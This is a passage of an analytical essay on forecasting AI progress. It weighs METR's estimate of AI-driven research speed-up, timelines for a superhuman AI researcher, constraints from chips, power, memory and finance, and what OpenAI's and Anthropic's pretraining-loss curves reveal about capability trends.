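They concluded that AI had sped progress up to about 1.7 times its historical rate, based on METR's estimates that the pace had risen to 1.9 times that rate and that AI accounted for 80% of the increase. This matches a simple calculation, since 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, which brings the pace to 1.72.

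The estimate of 1.7 is as uncertain as the figures used to calculate it. If AI's share is still 80%, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace implies an AI-driven pace of about 1.2 to 2.6. The overall pace of 1.4 for all developers' models implies 1.3, and the slope of 1.63 that dprkay fitted after a single jump implies about 1.5.

Kokotajlo's version of the August model was the most aggressive of the three, and even it put the chance of an AI-driven pace of 1.7 or higher by November at less than 4%. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had already put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind the group's AI 2027 scenario. A significant part of that change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it fully automated coding.

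METR's findings also count against one of the August inputs, the doubling time of the gain. It had been lengthened because Mythos Preview was regarded as ahead of the trend. If Anthropic's later models kept improving at the new pace, as METR found, less of that increase was justified.

For the new forecast the authors used six methods:

| Method | What it projects | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
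| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing experiments, at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | The growing effect of each extra point on research | July or December 2027 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
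| Davidson's toy model | The feedback from better AI to faster research | Some time in 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Research taste here means skill at choosing which experiments are worth running. Its line assumes no further acceleration, and the date is earlier or later depending on whether the authors allow for uncertainty in their inputs. The labour method is an exponential extrapolation like the one from August. The authors suspect that its curve is too slow, though any exaggeration by staff would bias it in the opposite direction.

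The two dates for uplift per ECI point rest on different assumptions about how much AI helped in late 2025. The method gives December 2027 if staff surveys are accurate, and July if AI gave no meaningful help at that time. Someone who accepts the present estimate but thinks AI was useless in late 2025 must conclude that uplift has grown faster, and so should expect the threshold sooner. Doubts about the earlier measurements make the forecast later only if they also apply to the present estimate.

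The filtered model gives the earliest date but is the hardest to interpret. It comes from running an existing model many times and keeping only the simulated futures in which AI-driven acceleration was about 1.7x in November 2026. Also requiring acceleration of 1.2x in May made the dates later, because growth from 1.2x to 1.7x is slower than in most of the futures that passed the first filter.

This procedure treats the 1.7 as if METR had measured it exactly. Suppose the acceleration could only be 1.7x, to which the model gave a 4% chance, or 1.2x, to which it gave 96%. To make the two equally probable, METR's evidence would have to be 24 times as likely if the acceleration were 1.7x as if it were 1.2x. METR's range is too wide to support that. A forecaster who trusts the August model should therefore conclude that the true acceleration is probably below 1.7x, while one who distrusts the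 model has less reason to rely on the few futures that pass the filter. Lifland and colleagues think their model was wrong somewhere but could not determine where.

Their overall forecasts do not depend on this method alone. They all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give AI a 35% to 65% chance of surpassing top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

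Others accepted METR's findings but drew weaker conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and noted that small differences in acceleration can shift the dates greatly. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agreed that full automation of AI research was closer, and approaching faster, than he had thought, but he was less confident than the AI Futures Project about what would follow. He thought a shortage of compute for experiments could still limit the speed-up.

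*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Davidson adds that METR was not confident of this and that Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. This is moderate support for extrapolating the new pace to late 2027 and much weaker support for extrapolating it further.

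### Whether agreement between methods is confirmation

In August Kokotajlo was struck that he got nearly the same date for the Automated Coder from uplift, revenue and time horizons. He had guessed the inputs before seeing the results, so the agreement made him somewhat more confident. A fourth method pointed to a similar time. The group estimated that events were moving at about 75% of the speed in its AI 2027 scenario, which would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027. At 60% of the scenario's speed, it would arrive in early 2028.

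This adds more confidence if the methods could have been wrong in different ways. Suppose each of three methods typically misses by 12 months. If their errors are independent, their average will typically miss by about seven months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average will typically miss by about 11 months, so the second and third methods add almost nothing.

The three August methods all used the same simulation of effective compute, so an error in its growth rate would move all three dates in the same direction. The same person chose the inputs for each method. The authors acknowledge that they may unconsciously have favoured inputs that confirmed their views, though they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland did see the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift inputs. The revenue method left particular room for judgement, because the authors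 replaced the observed tenfold growth with a lower figure of their own.

The trends may also have a common cause. *METR Time Horizons* calls it "a bit suspicious" that horizons, effective compute and AI companies' revenue were all growing about tenfold a year, but considers coincidence the more likely explanation. If the growth of effective compute drives the other two, however, extrapolating all three trends provides little more evidence than extrapolating one.

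In November the overlap was greater, because the filtered model, the research-taste line and the calculation of uplift per ECI point all use the faster pace that METR found. If Anthropic's true pace is 1.4 times the old one, all three dates are too early. Cotra also started from METR's report, but she assumed that the acceleration compounds and reached an even more dramatic result, superintelligence within a year. Her argument interprets the same evidence differently and adds no new observation of how fast AI is improving.

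The automation levels and the labour uplift are more independent, since neither requires METR's estimate of the pace. They give late 2027 and mid-2028, at least most of a year later than the filtered model. Both still rely on information from Anthropic, and staff who overrate their tools could bias the results. But neither method allows for AI speeding up progress further, which could make their dates too late. Together they are reasonable evidence that the threshold could be less than two years away, but they do little to confirm February 2027.

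Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare a wider range of methods in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. Expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute have all moved towards earlier dates for AI that can do most economically valuable work. They consider this a stronger signal because the methods are independent, but warn that all of them have serious limitations. Surveys and markets do differ more from a compute model than the AI Futures Project's methods differ from one another. But they may not be fully independent, because experts and traders read about the same benchmark results, and many of them have probably read the same forecasts.

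Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test influential models by varying their assumptions and comparing their predictions with what happens. An inexpensive way to do this in part would be to give several teams the same evidence, have each choose its inputs without seeing the others' results, and compare the dates. The August update was a small experiment of this kind, although its authors had discussed the evidence with one another. Using the same model, they got medians ranging from November 2027 to January 2030.

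## Inputs that cannot keep growing

Capabilities have grown because developers have used more money, chips, electricity, training data and researchers, and more efficient algorithms. If growth in one of these inputs slows, capabilities should grow more slowly too, unless something else speeds up to compensate. The extrapolations above mostly leave this out.

### Splitting growth between hardware and software

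If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold. The time needed to reach N times the present level is

years = ln N / (ln 4 + ln 3)

For a target 1,000 times away, this gives about 2.8 years. Measured in logarithms, hardware contributes 56% of the growth (ln 4 / ln 12) and software the other 44%. Economists call this kind of calculation growth accounting.

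The table keeps efficiency growing threefold a year and changes only the growth of compute.

| Yearly growth of compute | Yearly growth of effective compute | Years to 1,000 times the present level |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 12x | 2.8 |
| 2.5x | 7.5x | 3.4 |
| 2x | 6x | 3.9 |
| None | 3x | 6.3 |

If growth falls from 4x to 2x now, the target is delayed by about 13 months, but if the fall comes two years from now, the delay is less than four months. A shortage that begins in 2029 can therefore do little to delay a threshold that forecasters expect in 2027 or 2028.

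The table is too optimistic because researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so a shortage of chips would probably slow efficiency gains as well. If efficiency growth fell from 3x to 2x while compute growth fell from 4x to 2x, the target would be five years away.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, made a similar adjustment in February. By extrapolating the pace of 2025, they put the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence at late 2027 to mid-2029. They moved it to mid-2028 to mid-2030 after accounting for slower growth in training compute and human labour. Their forecasts have changed since, but the shift of six months to a year is a reasonable guide to how much such a slowdown would delay the transition.

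Analysts usually estimate algorithmic progress from the growth that compute does not explain, so an error in the estimate of compute leads to an error in the estimate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. But Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess, which they called extremely uncertain, was that no company had carried out a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's in the year after its release in February 2025. If effective compute grew 12-fold that year and training runs grew fivefold, algorithms contributed a factor of 2.4. If training runs did not grow, algorithms contributed the full factor of 12, and a chip shortage would threaten the trend much less.

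### Chips sold, chips installed and capacity to run agents

Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs of this are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the estimates' 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two, and a chip that a company has received may not be running yet.

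The total stock of chips has grown faster than this, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. It tripled in 2025 to the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, so companies added about 13 million that year. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, companies will add 33 million in 2026 and 83 million in 2027, and the stock will grow 2.7-fold and then 2.6-fold. A forecaster who extrapolates the 3.3-fold average would miss this slowdown, which can be predicted from the sales figures.

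Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while the chips' raw arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). An agent produces its output one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to fetch data from memory and exchange results with other chips. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, therefore counts memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic, and newer chips do much better on this combined measure.

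The 4.6 figure is better for estimating how many AI workers companies could run, while the 2.6 figure is closer to what matters for pretraining. Reinforcement learning falls in between, because the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them. With efficiency growing threefold a year, using 4.6 instead of 2.6 would bring the target in the table forward by about nine months.

### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

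A company's computing power can grow faster than the world's only as long as its share of the total keeps rising. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for the world.

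If the two companies start at 20% of the world's stock and keep growing at 4x a year while the world grows at 3x, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. At the 2.6-fold growth that Li reports for the world's stock, they would reach 80% in just over three years, in early 2029. Google, Meta and others want more chips too, so the two companies would probably have to slow down sooner.

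After that, fourfold growth would require world spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, even though chips keep getting cheaper for the same performance. Epoch AI considers spending of about $1 trillion plausible for 2027. Doubling that each year would give $8 trillion in 2030, or nearly 8% of the world's present output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI is by then making the economy grow dramatically faster.

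If spending levels off, compute growth will slow but not stop. Companies that spend the same amount every year still add to their stock of chips, and each new generation of chips is better. They can also keep training new models on the chips they already have.

### Electricity, packaging and memory

AI chips already draw tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports the International Energy Agency's November projection that data centres of all kinds will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours (an average of 114 gigawatts) in 2030 under governments' stated policies.

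OpenAI's data centre capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, reaching 1.9 gigawatts. If it kept tripling every year, it would reach 154 gigawatts at the end of 2029, more than the average power the International Energy Agency expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030. OpenAI plans for slower growth. It expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, which Epoch AI translates into growth of about 2.5-fold a year. Computing power can grow somewhat faster than electricity use, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

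The agency's *World Energy Outlook* attributes the limits on growth to slow grid connections and to shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging (the step that joins a processor to its memory). 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), a Chinese news report on the outlook, compares the demand from fewer than 100 data centre projects to the United Kingdom's peak demand. Planned projects are a poor guide to future compute because developers will not manage to connect all of them.

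Memory may be the tightest of these limits now. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) treats the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, as the bottleneck in making AI chips. Memory's share of the chips' component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63%, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The rise is consistent with a shortage, although designers have also been putting more memory on each chip. Higher prices encourage manufacturers to build more factories, but construction takes years.

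### Borrowed money

In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course in the third quarter to exceed the cash from their operations. They would then have to use savings, borrow or sell shares to keep increasing their investment. The Bank of England has warned that heavy borrowing for AI infrastructure could increase risks to financial stability.

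Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Its evidence is nearly $50 billion of debt behind one Anthropic building programme, which the company announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for chips and the rest for five data centres. Separate companies borrow the money, buy the equipment or build the data centres, and repay their lenders from the rent.

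Most of the lenders relied on other companies as well as Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the chips together with Google, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the chip debt, and Google gave similar support for the data centres. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the debt Broadcom backed, but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion it did not back. The backed debt also gets repaid first, which explains part of the difference.

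So lenders will take some direct risk on an AI developer, but most of this money depended on suppliers that profit from the same boom. If demand for AI disappointed, the developer would be less able to pay and the suppliers' business would suffer at the same time. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, which would cost about $760 billion at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt. That is 15 times the debt in this case. Epoch AI's conclusion is convincing for the next year or so, but lenders can stop lending within weeks, and past borrowing trends would not predict when.

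### Researchers and training data

Estimates from media reports suggest that OpenAI's staff grows about 1.7-fold a year and Anthropic's about threefold. These counts are uncertain, because market research firms put OpenAI's staff at about twice the number in media reports. Threefold growth would multiply Anthropic's staff by 81 in four years, so it has to slow down. Some of this growth may also come from hiring researchers away from rivals, which speeds up one company without adding researchers to the field.

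Training data is harder to count, since developers rarely disclose what they use. A common rule of thumb is that a larger pretraining run works best when the model and the amount of text grow in equal proportion, so four times the compute calls for twice the text. People do not write twice as much every year, so developers have to make better use of old text or generate new text with models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists data and energy among the bottlenecks that could slow progress or make it plateau before 2030.

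Reinforcement learning reduces the need for text because the model learns from its own attempts, but it needs a supply of tasks that can be graded reliably. Models can help write these tasks, though the longest and most open-ended are the hardest to grade.

### Gains that a company can make only once

Some fast growth comes from moving resources from one use to another, and it has to end when little is left to move. The main recent example is the shift of compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

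Suppose a company uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning. If it increases that amount tenfold a year while its total training compute grows threefold, the share grows by a factor of 3.3 each year.

| Time | Share of compute for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Start | 1% |
| After 1 year | 3.3% |
| After 2 years | 11% |
| After 3 years | 37% |
| After 3¼ years | 50% |

For the first two years, this takes little compute away from pretraining, which still gets about 90% of the total. But once reinforcement learning's share reaches half, the company can double it only once more, and only by giving up pretraining. From then on, compute for reinforcement learning can grow little faster than the total, at about threefold a year. If capabilities rise with the logarithm of that compute, progress from reinforcement learning will slow by more than half.

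The date of the slowdown depends heavily on the starting share, which companies keep secret. If the company had started at 0.1%, it would reach half after a little over five years, nearly two years later. A lower starting share may be why the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted for 2026 or 2027 had not appeared by November 2026, or something else may have offset it.

A one-time gain of this kind still brings a threshold closer. *METR Time Horizons* compares two years of doublings every 3.5 months with two years of doublings every seven. The faster pace leaves models with time horizons about ten times as long, a lead equal to two more years of progress at the slower pace. Someone who expects the old pace to return should therefore extrapolate it from the present level, not from the old trend line.

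An unusually large model can have the same effect, and Claude Mythos Preview may have been one. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it was about five times as large. A company cannot make such a jump every few months.

A more recent case is OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that this use, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. At that rate, if it started at 1% of the company's compute and total compute grew fourfold a year, it would reach half the total in about seven months. The growth must slow soon, but by then the company may have permanently changed how it does research.

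### Whether new inputs will replace the old ones

The overall trend has continued even though sceptics have often pointed to an input that was about to run out. Progress in capabilities did not slow when growth in chip sales fell from sixfold to 2.5-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the 2024 speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. A long trend may consist of many shorter ones, each fading as another takes over.

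This is a good reason not to predict a slowdown just because one input is running out. It is a weaker reason to expect the same pace to continue indefinitely. People pay most attention to trends that have survived, and the next input may not arrive on time or be large enough. Compute has also grown quickly throughout this period, so the record doesn't show what happens when it stops growing.

AI labour is the most important candidate for the next input because it could replace growth in the number of human researchers. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents running at once on the most capable current models. Even a small fraction of these would far outnumber the researchers at AI companies. Whether AI labour could sustain progress without faster growth in chips depends on how well it substitutes for experiments.

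The agents also have to compete for chips with experiments, training and customers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world can serve is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for them is growing about tenfold. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply would grow about ninefold in two years. Companies would have to raise prices, turn customers away or give less compute to research. An AI researcher may cost less than a human one but still use chips that the company needs for a valuable experiment.

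The price of renting chips needs to be read alongside the pace of AI progress, because it would rise if chips were running short or if AI labour had become so useful that companies would pay more to run it. Todd reports that the price rose about 30% in the four months to spring 2026, after historically falling by about 30% a year. High prices would suggest that compute is the limit if capabilities were slowing, but that companies are getting more out of each chip if progress were still fast.

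Better evidence would come from a period in which one input slows and the others do not. If a company's hiring levelled off while its algorithms kept improving at the same rate, with no extra compute for experiments, AI labour would probably be replacing human labour. If reinforcement learning already took half of a company's training compute and its models still improved as fast as before, some other source of progress must have replaced the one-off gain from increasing that share. Companies have the staffing, compute and efficiency data needed for both tests, but publish little of it.

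Outsiders can watch whether growth in the leading companies' total compute slows towards the 2.5-fold growth of chip sales, and whether capabilities then improve more slowly. This test takes time because a company must install new chips, run experiments on them and train a model before those chips affect capabilities. Fast progress in 2026 partly reflects chips that companies bought in 2025, so it is weak evidence that progress could stay fast during a chip shortage in 2028.

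## New training methods and sudden changes of pace

A new training method may give outsiders no warning, whereas a shortage of chips shows up in sales figures well before it slows AI progress. A new method can make an extrapolation wrong by causing capabilities to improve faster than the old trend. It can also make the quantity a forecaster tracks a poor guide to capabilities, so that the quantity stays on trend while models get much better.

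There was both a new training method and a sudden change of pace from 2024, when OpenAI and then other developers used reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models. These models learned to work for longer, try alternatives and correct their own mistakes.

### What pretraining loss missed

To calculate pretraining loss, a developer gives the base model a text and records the probability that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. As Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

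loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

If the base model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 80%, 50% and 20%, its average loss on them is 0.84. The model predicts each token directly, without writing out steps first, so the loss doesn't measure whatever reinforcement learning adds later.

OpenAI published its loss data in November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's reply, gives the losses of four OpenAI models next to their scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index. The four are GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the reasoning models o1 and o3.

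| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Suppose a forecaster had used GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 to work out how loss relates to capability. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher. At that rate, o3, whose loss was 0.002 lower than GPT-4o's, should have scored less than one point higher than GPT-4o, but it scored 22 points higher. The error is equal to about 16 months of progress at the pace of that time. The forecaster would also have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher.

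Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5. That is nearly 16 points a year, about the company's normal pace.

A one-time correction for reasoning models would not have fixed the problem, at least among open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to fit an equation that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points for each year later a model was released (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models were improving by 13.3 points a year, so loss did not reflect about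 half of their progress. Ivanov warns that the result may not carry over to the leading companies' closed models.

### OpenAI's loss curve

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki nevertheless proposed loss as a common measure for AI developers. Loss summarises broad ability in one number, saturates more slowly than benchmarks, and is available before the riskier second stage of training.

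According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly improved for nearly three years after GPT-4. Mowshowitz concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 came from reasoning and other later training, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Loss then fell steeply, to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model in November 2026.

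In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two line segments to the 13 models that OpenAI had listed, leaving out the unreleased one. Loss fell by 0.022 a year up to a break in February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of between four and ten times.

A forecast depends heavily on which slope the forecaster uses. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Getting there from 0.732 would take about two and a half to four months at the new pace and 17 to 28 months at the old one. But nobody knows what models will be able to do at that loss. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

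Some of the curve's shape could also reflect how OpenAI measured it. Models divide text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary, and OpenAI changed the vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. If the new vocabulary covers the same code with 2% fewer tokens, each token is slightly harder to predict, and a loss of 0.904 becomes 0.922. That increase equals ten months of progress on the old trend, so the new vocabulary could have hidden real progress in 2024. It could not have produced a break in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the vocabulary again.

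The philosopher Toby Ord raised another doubt. OpenAI measured loss on code, and developers have been training recent models more heavily on code. This is less worrying because Ivanov got similar results for his open-weight models whether he used code, web pages or a mixture. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

### Why loss fell faster

AI may have helped OpenAI's researchers find better methods, or OpenAI may have recovered from earlier failures or used more compute. All three explanations could be partly true, but they imply different futures.

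Steady growth in compute would not by itself make loss fall faster. Researchers usually describe the relation with a scaling law:

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

Here C is effective compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and A and α are constants. If C grows by the same factor every year, the removable part of the loss shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the loss falls by less each year. For the yearly drop in loss to go from 0.022 to 0.156, effective compute must grow nearly eight times as fast on a logarithmic scale, even if E is zero. If it had been growing tenfold a year, it would now have to grow about 50-million-fold in a year. That is not credible, so the effective compute behind OpenAI's base models must have grown unusually slowly before 2026.

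This fits the account in gw's Shortform (gw, 2026), a series of comments on the forum LessWrong. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, longer than the three or four months that outsiders usually estimate for the largest training runs. OpenAI would have had time to apply its backlog of human research to progressively larger runs, using chips it had accumulated. gw criticises METR for not discussing this explanation, and thinks any alternative has to be shown to be better.

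The long-run average supports part of the argument. From GPT-3.5 in 2022 to GPT-6.2 Astra in late 2026, loss fell by about 0.23 in four to five years, or roughly 0.05 a year. The new pace is about three times that average, compared with seven times the pace of the slow stretch. A company can also use efficiency gains to make its models cheaper without lowering their loss, so its methods may have been improving even while the loss of its released models stayed flat.

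If OpenAI is working through a backlog of ideas, the pace should drop when the backlog runs out, whereas it should hold or increase if AI is doing more and more of the research. The unreleased November model was 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra, which is no sign of a slowdown, but two years of ideas would not run out in a few months anyway. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would separate the effect of bigger training runs from that of better methods. It would not show whether people or AI had found those methods.

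### Anthropic's loss curve

Anthropic's data of 4 December can be compared only loosely with OpenAI's, and only for changes in loss, because the two companies measured loss on different text.

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
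| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview, loss fell by about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to the November model, it fell by 0.043 a year, about twice as fast. The speedup is somewhat smaller if Anthropic was using Mythos Preview before announcing it. Adding two months to the later period would reduce its pace to 0.033 a year, about 1.6 times the earlier one.

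According to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), METR also sees loss falling faster at Anthropic in 2026, though less clearly than at OpenAI. METR thinks the difference could be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. This supports gw's view that the figure of seven reflects OpenAI's bad years as much as its good one. But a backlog at OpenAI cannot explain why Anthropic sped up too.

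Larger training runs do not explain Anthropic's progress well either. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the company's 2026 models, including ones that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and many took far less. Outsiders had often guessed higher. Ryan Greenblatt had speculated that Mythos took about 10²⁷, and it could be an exception, since McCandlish said "most". But Kaplan attributes the growth in capabilities mainly to better algorithms, though the experiments to find them still use a lot of compute.

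### Why capability indices show no matching break

If OpenAI's base models suddenly began improving much faster, one would expect its scores on capability tests to do the same. METR found no break in early 2026 in the ECI or in its own METR Capability Index. Techkoll reports that three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested a reason on 5 December. According to them, models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they write while working on a problem. Progress in this skill can raise scores while loss barely changes, and both indices let models write as much as is useful.

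Suppose an index rises by 16 points in each of two years. In the first year, 14 points come from better use of tokens and 2 from a better base model. In the second, 5 come from better use of tokens and 11 from a better base model. The base model's contribution has grown more than fivefold, but the index has risen at the same rate.

Anthropic's figures show that its index can rise over short periods with little improvement in the base model. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the index rose by 4.7 points while loss fell by only 0.002. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, it rose by 4.8 points while loss fell by 0.011. The two gains were almost equal, although the base model improved much more in the second step.

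METR presents the explanation as a hypothesis, in a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. The hypothesis requires one kind of progress to slow at about the time another speeds up, which would be something of a coincidence. Benchmarks near saturation could also hide a real speed-up. One way to test the hypothesis would be to retest OpenAI's models with the same small limit on output tokens. If METR's researchers are right, the break should then appear in the scores. If the smooth index is the sum of two unsteady trends, it is a weaker reason to expect the same pace next year.

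The ECI does show an earlier break, in 2024. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that only OpenAI sped up then. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled when reasoning models arrived, and for a while its models were the frontier. Anthropic's slope doubled only in late 2025, which took it past OpenAI. Each company sped up once, so the frontier's pace did not quadruple. Perhaps the speedup at Anthropic, which METR attributes mainly to AI assistance, came instead from large-scale reinforcement learning, which benefited Anthropic a year later than OpenAI.

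If the speed-up came from one method, reinforcement learning, it gives no reason to expect another speed-up. However, reinforcement learning does not lower pretraining loss, and Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026, so something else must have improved as well. The three Sonnet models also suggest that Anthropic was already getting most of its progress from training after pretraining by early 2025, so the later change could only have been an increase in that training.

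### Recognising a break as it happens

Analysts can now date the 2024 break fairly well because they have two years of later models, but someone trying to spot a break as it happens has only a few. Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year and the pace doubles to 30. A company releases a model at the moment of the break and another every three months, and each score is typically off by two points. The table gives the typical error when analysts estimate the new slope using only the models released since the break.

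| Time since the break | Models | Typical error (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 | 11 |
| 6 months | 3 | 6 |
| 12 months | 5 | 2.5 |

After three months, the error in the estimate is not much smaller than the change itself. After six months, an analyst could be reasonably confident that the pace had increased, but the new pace could be anywhere from one and a half times to nearly three times the old one. Publication delays add to the wait.

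METR's original report in March 2025 mentioned that time horizons might have sped up in 2024 to doubling every three to five months, but only six data points supported the estimate, according to *METR Time Horizons*. METR confirmed it in January 2026 with an enlarged task suite. Forecasters who had waited for confirmation spent most of a year using a doubling time about twice as long as it should have been.

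Choosing the date of the break is another source of error, because analysts usually look at the chart first and place the break where the line seems to bend. An analyst might try ten possible dates and accept any that passes a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 40%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the chance is lower in practice, but still well above 5%. In its study of acceleration, Epoch AI guarded against this by accepting a break in its piecewise curve only if the better fit justified the extra parameters, and by checking whether leaving out any single model would change which curve predicted best.

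The date chosen for a break in the trend can greatly change the estimated speedup. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published estimates that placed the break at different models, which *Over eight months of progress in two* compares. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the index's growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times, but that estimate depended on what happened in two months.

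It is also impossible to tell from a single high score whether the index has jumped once or started rising faster. At 67.4 points a year, the index gains about 11 points in two months, compared with fewer than three at the old pace. A one-off jump of 8.6 points on top of the old pace would have put Mythos Preview at the same level. But after a year, the total gain would be 24 points with the one-off jump and 67 with the faster pace.

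Nine days later, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which scored in line with the old trend. But if Mythos belonged to a larger tier of models, as the leak suggested, Opus 4.7 was not its successor, so the result did not settle whether the trend had changed. A forecaster who fits one line through models of different sizes will see breaks and recoveries that only reflect which size the company released last.

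Anthropic said that the gains it could identify came from human research without significant help from AI. It had interviewed the people involved but kept the details secret. The loss curve, published eight months later, shows a much lower loss for Mythos Preview than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is consistent with Greenblatt's guess that better or larger pretraining caused the gains.

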